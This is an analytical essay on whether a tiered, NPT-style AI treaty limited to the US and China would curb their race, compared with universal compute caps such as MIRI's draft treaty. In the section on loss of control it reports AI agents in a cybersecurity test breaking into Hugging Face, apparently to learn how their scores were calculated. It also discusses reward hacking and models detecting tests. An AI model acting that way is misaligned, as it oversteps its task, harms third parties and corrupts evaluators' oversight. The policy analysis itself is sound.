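# Would a Two-Tier AI Treaty Leave the US–China Race Intact?

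## What a tiered AI treaty is and why the nuclear precedent raises a doubt

A tiered AI treaty is a proposed international agreement that would let a few permitted states, in practice the United States and China, continue developing the most capable AI systems while all other states (the excluded states) gave up that work. It is modelled on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognised five states as nuclear powers and committed its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons.

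The NPT limited who could have nuclear weapons, and it worked better than most observers in the 1960s expected. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. Today nine states have the bomb, as Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk. He gives the treaty only part of the credit, alongside security guarantees, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against acquiring the weapons. But the states that the treaty allowed to have nuclear weapons went on competing with one another, and by his figure the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 of them trained on each other when the Cold War ended. A similar AI treaty might hold the number of AI powers at two and leave those two racing as hard as before.

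### How the NPT divides its members

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that test: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. The date also closed the group to later nuclear powers, so India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could have joined only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

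Those duties differ sharply between the two groups. Under Article I, the five undertake not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons. Under Article III, they also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards cover all their peaceful nuclear activities, and the article does not require the five to accept them. In return, Article IV preserves every party's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the parties able to share equipment and know-how undertake to do so.

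Article VI is a single sentence in which every party, not only the five nuclear-weapon states, undertakes to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. It sets no ceiling on warheads, no deadline, and no procedure for judging whether anyone is negotiating in good faith. Robichaud calls it "a mandate with no timeline". The drafters did set deadlines in Article III, which gave the original non-nuclear-weapon members 180 days from the treaty's entry into force to open talks on safeguards, and 18 months from the start of those talks to bring an agreement into force.

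The treaty's rules on amendment and duration also protect the position of the five. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state, so any one of the five can block a stricter Article VI. The treaty also required the parties to decide by majority, 25 years after it took effect, whether to extend it indefinitely or only for a fixed period. In May 1995 they chose indefinite extension, so they can no longer make renewal depend on progress towards disarmament.

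*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one explanation, from Boudreaux and colleagues, for why two bitter rivals agreed to the NPT. An earlier American scheme, the Baruch Plan, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained by stopping other countries from getting the bomb. If that account is right, the superpowers shared an interest in excluding others, and the treaty did not require them to settle their own contest first.

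Horizontal proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states, and vertical proliferation is its growth, in number or power, in states that already have it. Articles I to III deal with horizontal proliferation in detail, while Article VI is the only operative article that deals with vertical proliferation. Robichaud judges that the wider regime contained horizontal proliferation but had much less success with vertical proliferation.

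### From warheads to AI systems

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Horizontal proliferation of AI would mean that more states get frontier systems, and vertical proliferation would mean that the states permitted to have them build steadily more capable ones, perhaps eventually superintelligence.

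A treaty on AI would have to guard against at least two dangers. The first is misuse, where people deliberately use AI to do harm, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. The second is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they can no longer correct it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) lists both among the reasons states might have for an agreement, along with rising unemployment and military AI that undermines deterrence. It gives engineered pandemics as an example of misuse and human extinction as the worst outcome of autonomous AI. Non-proliferation bears on misuse because fewer holders of a dangerous system means fewer people who could use it to do harm. Its bearing on loss of control is less clear. A stored warhead does nothing until someone fires it, but an advanced AI system might do harm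 that nobody ordered, even in a state the treaty allows to have it.

Two features that the NPT relies on have no ready equivalent in AI. One is the test explosion, a public and unmistakable event that settled which states belonged to the upper tier. No single event marks a state's arrival at the AI frontier. Many proposals therefore focus on computing hardware, treating it much as the nuclear regime treats enriched uranium and plutonium. Robichaud also thinks computing power is the most likely choke point, because outsiders can locate and observe the large server clusters that train leading models, though they would struggle to tell whether the owners were using them for good or harmful purposes.

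AI also lacks the line that Article IV of the NPT draws between peaceful and military use. Under the NPT, excluded states gave up nuclear weapons but could keep nuclear power. With AI, the dangerous system and the useful one may be the same, and Robichaud observes that safety experts worry as much about powerful civilian systems with the wrong goals as about military ones. Excluded states would therefore give up the most advanced AI, which has uses across the whole economy, and this is a larger sacrifice than the NPT required of any state.

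Critics of the comparison argue, among other things, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz answers that an analogy can serve as a warning even where it would fail as a blueprint. The doubt about tiered treaties is such a warning. It rests on the structure of the nuclear bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons accepted firm, inspected duties and the nuclear states promised to negotiate. An AI treaty could have the same structure no matter how much AI differs from nuclear weapons.

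### Three designs, by whom they bind

Proposals to limit AI by treaty differ in scope, enforcement and duration, but whom they bind matters most for the US–China race.

At one end, the treaty limits frontier AI development only in the excluded states. The permitted states agree to keep frontier AI from spreading, for instance by withholding advanced chips. Hatz notes that schemes built around a "club" of advanced states risk deepening global inequality, a complaint critics also make about the nuclear regime.

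A middle design adds loose norms for the permitted states. These states might promise to consult each other, share safety research or negotiate limits later. The NPT is a treaty of this kind, with Article VI as the loose norm.

The far end of the range is a universal limit, a cap or ban that binds every party equally, including the leading states. Finke works through a scenario in which the NATO members and China all accept the same compute cap, a limit on the computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. The parties would then raise the cap in steps as agreed conditions were met. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models beneath the cap, so a universal limit of this kind would slow vertical proliferation without ending it.

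| Design | What the excluded states owe | What the permitted states owe | Nearest existing treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds excluded states only | No frontier AI development | Not to help others reach the frontier | The NPT without Article VI |
| Adds loose norms for permitted states | No frontier AI development | The same, plus promises with no number or date | The NPT as it stands |
| Universal limit | Every party accepts the same cap or ban | No permitted tier | The Biological Weapons Convention |

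The permitted states could also accept binding limits on their own AI development, either by treaty or through matched commitments. Such self-restraint, which a tiered treaty allows but does not require, would fall between the middle design and the universal limit. If the limits were strict enough, a tiered treaty would affect the race almost as a universal limit would, but the two groups of states would still differ in status, because only the permitted states would be at the frontier, working under a ceiling.

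No AI treaty of any of these kinds exists. Finke's agreement is a hypothetical, and so are the tiered ones.

### The starting position in late 2026

Any such treaty would take effect in a race that American and Chinese companies dominate. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The scores behind the estimate run to December 2025. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about 145, slightly below the roughly 147 scored by OpenAI's o3, which had been available since April. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.

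Measurements from 2026 give a mixed picture of how far Chinese models trail the frontier. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The evidence was Kimi K3's first place in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, the building of the visible parts of websites. In the same evaluator's broader text ranking, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's flagship until June. A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index, cited in the essay *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. CAISI's own comparison after the release was also preliminary, and its estimate of Kimi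 K3's skill at cyberattack came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

The most recent figure is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December. It compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, and uses a different index from Epoch's. In May, Epoch AI made a similar comparison on its own index and found a lag of four months since January. Neither number measures the gap between China and the United States, since some American companies also publish open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed. Epoch's latest direct estimate for the two countries is still seven months, but the 2026 evidence suggests that the gap may now be shorter.

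In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer give another reason a gap in months can mislead. They argue that any slowdown should be judged by how the gap would look if the United States slowed. They separate the capability China builds with its own chips, talent and data from the capability it derives from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). To the extent that Chinese progress depends on American models, an American slowdown would also slow China, and the present gap would be a poor guide to how quickly China could overtake.

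Companies are racing too. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. A treaty that permitted both states to develop frontier AI would therefore permit many competing developers, and the two governments would have to restrain them through their own laws.

This starting position raises the questions of whether the race between the United States and China would survive a treaty that excluded everyone else from it, and whether such a treaty would still lower the risk of catastrophe if the permitted states accepted no limits on themselves. The treaty could lower the risk without slowing the race, because two racing states might be less dangerous than ten.

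## The view that limiting AI to a few states is itself a gain

Supporters of a tiered treaty claim that two racers are safer than ten, so they need not show that the treaty would stop the United States and China from racing. Each additional government building frontier AI may skimp on safety work, lose control of a system or let terrorists get hold of one. The number of possible rivalries also grows faster than the number of states, from one pair among two states to 45 among ten.

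Supporters' main evidence is the nuclear record. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) calls the post-war nuclear order "remarkably successful" because few states got the bomb, nuclear powers fought no direct wars, and nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon since 1945 except in tests. The claim about wars is a little too strong. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts how India struck targets deep inside Pakistan during several days of fighting in May 2025. But neither country belongs to the NPT, so supporters can cite the fighting as an example of what would happen if more states had the bomb. A harder problem is that the post-war order also included arms treaties that put some limits on the superpowers, so the record cannot show what non-proliferation would have achieved alone.

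### The NPT+ model

The most developed version of the view comes from Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They argue that professional norms and national safety standards can restrain careless researchers and companies, but fail when a company or state stands to gain enough wealth or power by breaking them. If AI could shift the balance of power, they see four arrangements that might still work: a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, which they call NPT+; verified limits on AI development; an international body with a monopoly on the most advanced AI; and dominance by a single state. They think it is too early to say which is best, but judge NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral options.

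NPT+ allows limited competition within a small club of states. Members keep the technology from spreading to anyone else, agree on rules or norms for its use among themselves, and compensate the states that go without.

The authors say little about what the norms of use would contain, though they suggest that members might disclose their military doctrines to one another. They are more specific about compensating excluded states, which could use advanced AI through an application programming interface (API) that lets them send requests to a model kept on its owner's computers. This partly makes up for the lack of a clear line between peaceful and dangerous use, since a country could have the economic benefits of frontier AI without holding the system itself. But that country would depend on an owner who could cut off the service, whereas a state with its own reactors and fuel can run them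 even if others object.

The paper leaves the number of members open, but the distribution of hardware suggests two. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked chips that train and run AI, and China had 15 per cent. It also counts 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

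### Why powerful states might agree

Great powers tend to like non-proliferation because it confirms their lead. A cap on everyone's AI would require the leading state to give up an advantage and trust that its rival was not cheating, while NPT+ requires neither. Some forms of non-proliferation do not need the consent of the states they restrict. The United States imposed its chip export controls on its own, and the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of exporting countries, limit sales to countries outside the group.

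This argument is strongest when the permitted states already accept one another. A treaty that named China as a permitted state would confirm China's lead over the rest of the world, but it would also require Washington to accept China as a peer at the frontier. American chip controls since October 2022 have aimed to keep China from becoming one. A two-state treaty would therefore require a concession from the United States even if it did not limit American companies.

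Another attraction is that inspection could be less intrusive. Outsiders can track chips crossing a border without learning what happens inside a laboratory, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a ledger of advanced chips, or location trackers fitted to them, to make this easier. They argue that great powers would find close inspection of AI harder to accept than inspection of ordinary weapons. Enemies who see a list of a state's cyber weapons can repair the weaknesses those weapons exploit, whereas artillery shells are just as useful after an inspector has counted them. Even so, they expect AI to be harder to monitor than nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips, and they note that South Africa built nuclear weapons undetected.

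They also argue that cheating does less damage under NPT+. The tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first did, so the members can survive a breach by an outsider. If the United States or China secretly broke a cap on AI, the advantage might be large enough to make retaliation impossible, and the threat of retaliation usually holds agreements between rivals together.

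How far this applies to AI depends on whether late entrants stay behind. The authors think they might, because AI has large economies of scale and a leading system could help to build the next one. But a state that stole or distilled a frontier model could nearly catch up with the leaders. The argument also concerns the balance of power, which affects whether states will sign, and doesn't settle how much danger a late entrant adds. If a tenth government acquired a system that could help design a pathogen, the military balance might barely change, but terrorists might steal the system from that government.

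If AI is limited to a few states, those states are easier to monitor and bargain with. There are fewer suspects when something goes wrong, spies can concentrate on fewer targets, and two or three governments can agree on norms that ten could not. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because each government would still have to know what its own companies were doing.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

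NPT+ is a general model, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a mechanism that could enforce something like it. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that did not meet common safety standards. The agreement borrows from Article III of the NPT, which bars parties from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states that have not accepted safeguards.

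To qualify, a country would have to require its developers to notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computation (10^26 FLOP was the emerging threshold when Belfield wrote), assess the risks, protect the model from theft and share safety test results. The country would also have to track its advanced chips. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would shape the standards and help check compliance. A country could import chips in bulk only while it met the standards.

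Belfield thinks the threat would work because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Each of the sensitive goods that the nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. The main chokepoints are chip-design software, silicon wafers, advanced optics, the machines that print the finest circuits, and the factories that use them. The companies that control these steps are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would help little, since a new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the chips in question were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls could also be narrow.

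The agreement would grow out of the existing export controls in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry records every transfer. Reports from six companies (NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip, and auditors make random checks.
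3. Manufacturers build controls into the chips. A chip could prove its location by how quickly it answered a coded signal, for instance, or slow down unless it kept receiving an authorisation.
4. Participating states withhold chips from countries outside the safety regime.

Unlike the NPT, this design places countries in tiers according to their behaviour, so the upper tier has no closing date, and the conditions cover the safety of AI development as well as access to it. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose a related scheme, in which an international body certifies countries that meet minimum standards and other countries may refuse to sell specialised hardware to those without a certificate. Participants in Belfield's agreement would have to apply the standards at home, so the rules would bind the leading states too. But the standards govern how carefully a developer conducts a training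 run and do not limit how capable the resulting model may be. The threat of losing chips would also put less pressure on the United States, which designs the chips and whose allies make them, so its compliance would be mostly voluntary.

Belfield's upper tier also differs from the one in most proposals for a tiered treaty. He expects the International AI Agency to start as a group of American allies without China, because of US–China rivalry, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and the risk of espionage. He argues that the agreement would still treat China better than the present controls do, since China could regain access by giving verifiable assurances. He also proposes a joint frontier AI project led by the United States, which would extend the restrictions that keep China from the cutting edge. This tiered system would have one bloc at the top, and its purpose is partly to win the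 race with China.

That plan depended on China being unable to make its own advanced chips, which Belfield put "years if not decades away". The case for it has weakened since 2024, with Chinese models now trailing by months. According to The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in The New York Times in 2026 that the chip controls had failed and that the United States and China should strike a deal on AI safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons. A summary of the essay, *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China*, says he called for an AI equivalent of the NPT, in which Washington would drop the controls and the two powers would jointly keep advanced AI from rogue states and terrorists. Belfield would use chips to bring China under common rules, while Mallaby would give up the controls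 in return for China's help in policing everyone else. Mallaby's approach looks more workable if China becomes a major chip producer, because a chip regime would then need China as an enforcer.

### What its supporters concede

Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that NPT+ would divide the world into haves and have-nots. They think this is probably unavoidable if only some nations may have the most powerful AI, though access to the benefits and perhaps security guarantees could soften it. Belfield also expects complaints about this division, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent the conditions.

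The division would also strain the regime, because excluded states would press for looser rules, and so would companies in the permitted states that wanted to sell to them. After the Cold War, a weaker arrangement replaced the strict Western committee that had controlled exports to the communist bloc. Strong states may also ignore violations by friendly states. A partly enforced regime could even do harm, since a government with only a little computing power and a serious threat to face may be the most tempted to neglect safety.

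The larger concession is that NPT+ deliberately leaves the holders wide latitude so that they will accept it, and places no direct limit on how capable their systems become. Emery-Xu and colleagues say this approach is enough only if the risks level off as the technology matures.

### Whether great powers have ever accepted more

Supporters answer that a stricter treaty is not achievable. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Smaller states have given up weapons, as most did under the NPT, but they could rely on a stronger state for protection, which a great power cannot do.

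The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looks like a counterexample, because the major powers signed a ban on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The authors reply that these weapons could harm the side that used them and that nuclear weapons already served the same purpose better. British analysts judged at the time that biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of "the megaton bomb". The ban also suited powerful states, since biological weapons gave poor states a route to mass destruction. The convention has no provisions for verification, which the signatories could tolerate because a breach would not threaten them critically.

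This explains the signatures well but fits poorly with what followed, because the Soviet Union flagrantly violated the convention. Belfield attributes biological arms racing partly to a Soviet fear of falling behind. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads but evidently did not regard them as a full substitute for biological weapons. The convention shows great powers agreeing to ban something that at least one of them wanted. More important for AI, it also shows that a ban without inspections did not stop that state from pursuing it.

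The strategic arms treaties are a tougher test, since nothing could replace nuclear weapons. Under the START agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited the number of warheads they deployed. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once each side could be sure of striking back after an attack, an extra warhead was worth little. Read literally, their claim still holds, because START capped deployed numbers and left both countries free to develop new weapons. An AI equivalent might limit how many chips a country ran while leaving it free to build more capable models.

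START does count against a broader claim in the same paper, that great powers have not submitted to invasive checks like those the IAEA makes elsewhere. The paper lists START I and its successor, New START, as relying on "national technical means", such as satellites. But Belfield describes the START treaties as requiring intensive two-way monitoring with purpose-built equipment, and New START let each side inspect the other's bases. The two strongest military powers have therefore opened their most important weapons to a rival's inspectors when they thought the limits were worth having.

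Supporters of a tiered treaty can also point to START. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the NPT helped to make it possible, because with more nuclear states to worry about, Washington and Moscow might each have wanted more warheads. By this reasoning, restricting a technology to a few states makes it easier for those states to limit themselves later. New START's end in February 2026, with no successor, fits the argument but is awkward for supporters of a tiered treaty. Perry World House names American concern about China's nuclear build-up as one of the main obstacles to extending New START, along with Russia's war in Ukraine. The NPT permits China to have nuclear weapons, so keeping other states out did nothing to prevent that build-up. An AI treaty with only two permitted states would avoid this problem.

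But a treaty that allowed only the United States and China to develop frontier AI would run into the authors' own argument about precedent. The NPT disarmed none of the nuclear powers of its day, whereas this treaty would ask Russia, Britain, France and India to renounce what may be the most important military technology of the century. Britain and France might accept American protection instead. Russia and India have no such protector, and India has never accepted the lower tier of the NPT. The United States and China could try to deny them chips without their consent, but there is no more precedent for persuading Russia to give up frontier AI than for persuading the United States to cap its own.

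## The view that the leading states must bind themselves as well

Supporters of a tiered treaty worry mainly about frontier AI spreading to more states. Their critics worry more about loss of control, which could happen in a state that already has the technology and that the treaty allows to develop it. They reason in four steps:

1. Developers can lose control of an AI system in any frontier project, including one that a treaty permits.
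2. If the system is capable enough, it endangers every country, whichever one it came from.
3. Developers in a race cut back on the safety work that might prevent this.
4. A treaty that excludes most states and lets the leaders go on racing therefore leaves the main danger in place.

The first step follows from how developers train AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain that reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for hitting proxies for what people want, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Trainers can see what a system does but mostly cannot see why, so it may behave differently once it leaves the training environment. Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested. The paper's evidence includes a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face,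 a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test. The evaluator METR investigated and found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test calculated their scores. The agents belonged to a leading company in a state that any tiered treaty would permit to develop advanced AI.

An agent that breaks into a website is still far from a system that nobody can correct, and experts disagree about how likely such a system is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. The second step is less controversial if one accepts the first, because a system able to overpower the government of the country that built it could probably overpower others too, and it could spread copies of itself over the internet.

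The third step is that a race gives developers an incentive to neglect safety. Advanced AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, so a race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and staff away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to work on safety together. Officials who fear defeat may knowingly accept the danger. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that such officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

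Part of this reasoning also supports a tiered treaty. When several actors can each cause a disaster, the least cautious one determines the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Having fewer frontier projects lowers the chance that one of them is reckless. But the problem remains with two racers, and an excluded state that is years behind adds little to the danger until it catches up.

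### The risks of a race to the racers

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race endangers its participants in three ways. A state may be overtaken, since at most one side can reach superintelligence first, and that side might not be the United States. A race may also cause a war or end in loss of control.

War becomes more likely partly because armed forces would automate more of their decisions, perhaps including decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and would have less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each expect to win a war. And a state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead might attack first.

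The paper gives reasons to doubt that last possibility. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and either country might take that risk if it could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which both countries already regard as a possible cause of war.

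Excluding other states would do little to reduce these dangers, because they arise between the two permitted states, the United States and China. It might help slightly, for example by making it harder for a third party to inflame a crisis with AI-generated propaganda.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues also question whether there is a race to stop. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, since its public statements and actions do not suggest that it means to beat the United States there. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, who concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much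 of the lobbying behind it. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Public behaviour is weak evidence of what a government may be planning in secret. The claim that China's government is not racing is also narrower than it sounds. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else, where AGI means AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Chinese companies can compete fiercely and stay within months of the American frontier without their government racing in this sense.

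If the claim is right, the United States would give up less by accepting limits than many American officials assume. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that America is racing. A treaty that reserved frontier AI for the two countries without limiting either could strengthen that belief, but it could also weaken it by showing Beijing that Washington no longer meant to shut China out.

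### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises behind calls for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, and argues that those premises count against racing. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, so that even a nuclear-armed rival could not deter that state. The second is that states act rationally to protect their own survival and understand what superintelligence could do. From these premises the paper derives three dangers of racing: war, loss of control, and a concentration of power that would end democracy in the winning state.

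The argument about war depends on superintelligence being decisive, because a rival would risk attacking American data centres or chip factories only if it expected the project to leave it defenceless. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it would have nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, but it would need vast, visible facilities, and spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project. Or America's rivals might expect to win, in which case the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

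The risk of losing control of AI depends only partly on the premise. A system that could defeat the world's armed forces would be the worst possible system to lose control of. A decisive lead would also probably require AI to improve extremely fast, because rivals could match or sabotage slower progress, and that speed would leave little time to develop new methods of control. Both points depend on the premise, but any close race would create pressure to shift resources from safety to capabilities.

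Katzke and Futerman's argument about the danger to democracy rests on their premise that the system could dominate other countries. Whoever ran it could also dominate their own country, which would make a coup far easier. A system too weak to defeat a foreign army might still help a small group seize power at home, but their argument does not depend on this. They add that a race would force the project to proceed quickly and in secret, without public oversight.

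Someone who expects advanced AI to spread gradually through the world's economies, as industrial technology did, can therefore reject much of the argument. That person has also lost the main reason for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer a broader case, which covers five risks that could each kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
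- People who control AGI use it to dominate the world.
- A state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- Rapid disruptions pile up until social systems collapse.
- People gradually hand power to AI systems that each do what their users ask.

As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the five, only world domination and preventive war depend on AGI being decisive, or at least on states believing that it is. The five rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. They also doubt that the winner of a race could fully dominate the losers. If so, racing would bring a smaller benefit as well as greater harm.

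All this shows that two states would do better if neither raced, but not that one should hold back alone. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which it should not. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they think Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction, they will build. But if they were confident that China would hold back, they would have no reason to take the 10 per cent risk. Katzke and Futerman therefore call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other.

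They therefore propose a treaty that lets each side check on the other. They think even very imperfect checks could be enough, because both sides would lose so much in a race. A clause as vague as Article VI of the NPT would do little to create the necessary confidence.

### A treaty that caps everyone

People who agree on this problem disagree about how to solve it. Rendall and colleagues put more faith in shared safety research than in caps on development. They argue that a country that learns how to control advanced AI has every reason to tell its rivals, much as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

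*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They think that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the halt. The report includes a full model treaty of fifteen articles.

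Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty limits the amount of computation instead. It measures computing hardware against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
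| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Running a cluster of AI chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |

The treaty's upper limit on training, 10^24 FLOP, is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Under Belfield's chip agreement, safety rules would begin only at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times higher. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train more powerful general-purpose successors. The proposal cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, since it made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Those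 powers kept their navies, however, whereas this treaty would stop frontier development completely.

The threshold for chips follows from the thresholds for training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many chips. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Better algorithms would keep improving models below the cap, as in Finke's scenario. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that pace, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international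 technical body would decide which projects may continue under monitoring and which must stop. Parties could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" and accept this one only because they see no other way to make the halt last. Checking compliance would be harder than watching data centres, though they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

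Another gap is that the treaty allows people to run existing models. In August 2025 its authors judged that those models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the development of superintelligence much. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues were describing AI coding agents as having a crucial role in AI engineering. A halt that began now would probably need to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would be more invasive.

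### Equal limits, unequal government

The caps apply to every party, so an American company would face the same ceiling as a Brazilian one, but political control would be unequal. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, describes the draft as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other nations would join later. The two countries are the first members of an Executive Council and might remain its only members. The Council appoints the head of the technical body and sets that body's budget, and either member can veto its decisions.

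In one respect the MIRI draft is more unequal than the NPT. Its amendments take effect as soon as the Council agrees to them, while NPT amendments need a majority of all the parties. Other parties may submit recommendations, which the Council can ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. They would also need the Council's unanimous approval to buy equipment for making AI chips, even from another party. So although the treaty's limits apply to every party, the Council controls how it is governed.

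The limits are equal, but the United States and China have more power than other states in governing the treaty, which could weaken that equality. The technical body may authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considers safe, unless the United States or China objects. It may also apply lighter checks to sensitive sites such as military data centres, which the paper acknowledges could look unfair. Surprise inspections need the consent of both Council members, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. These problems are partly offset because inspectors from both countries must approve every training run above 10^22 FLOP in person, and each country continues its own intelligence work to check on the other.

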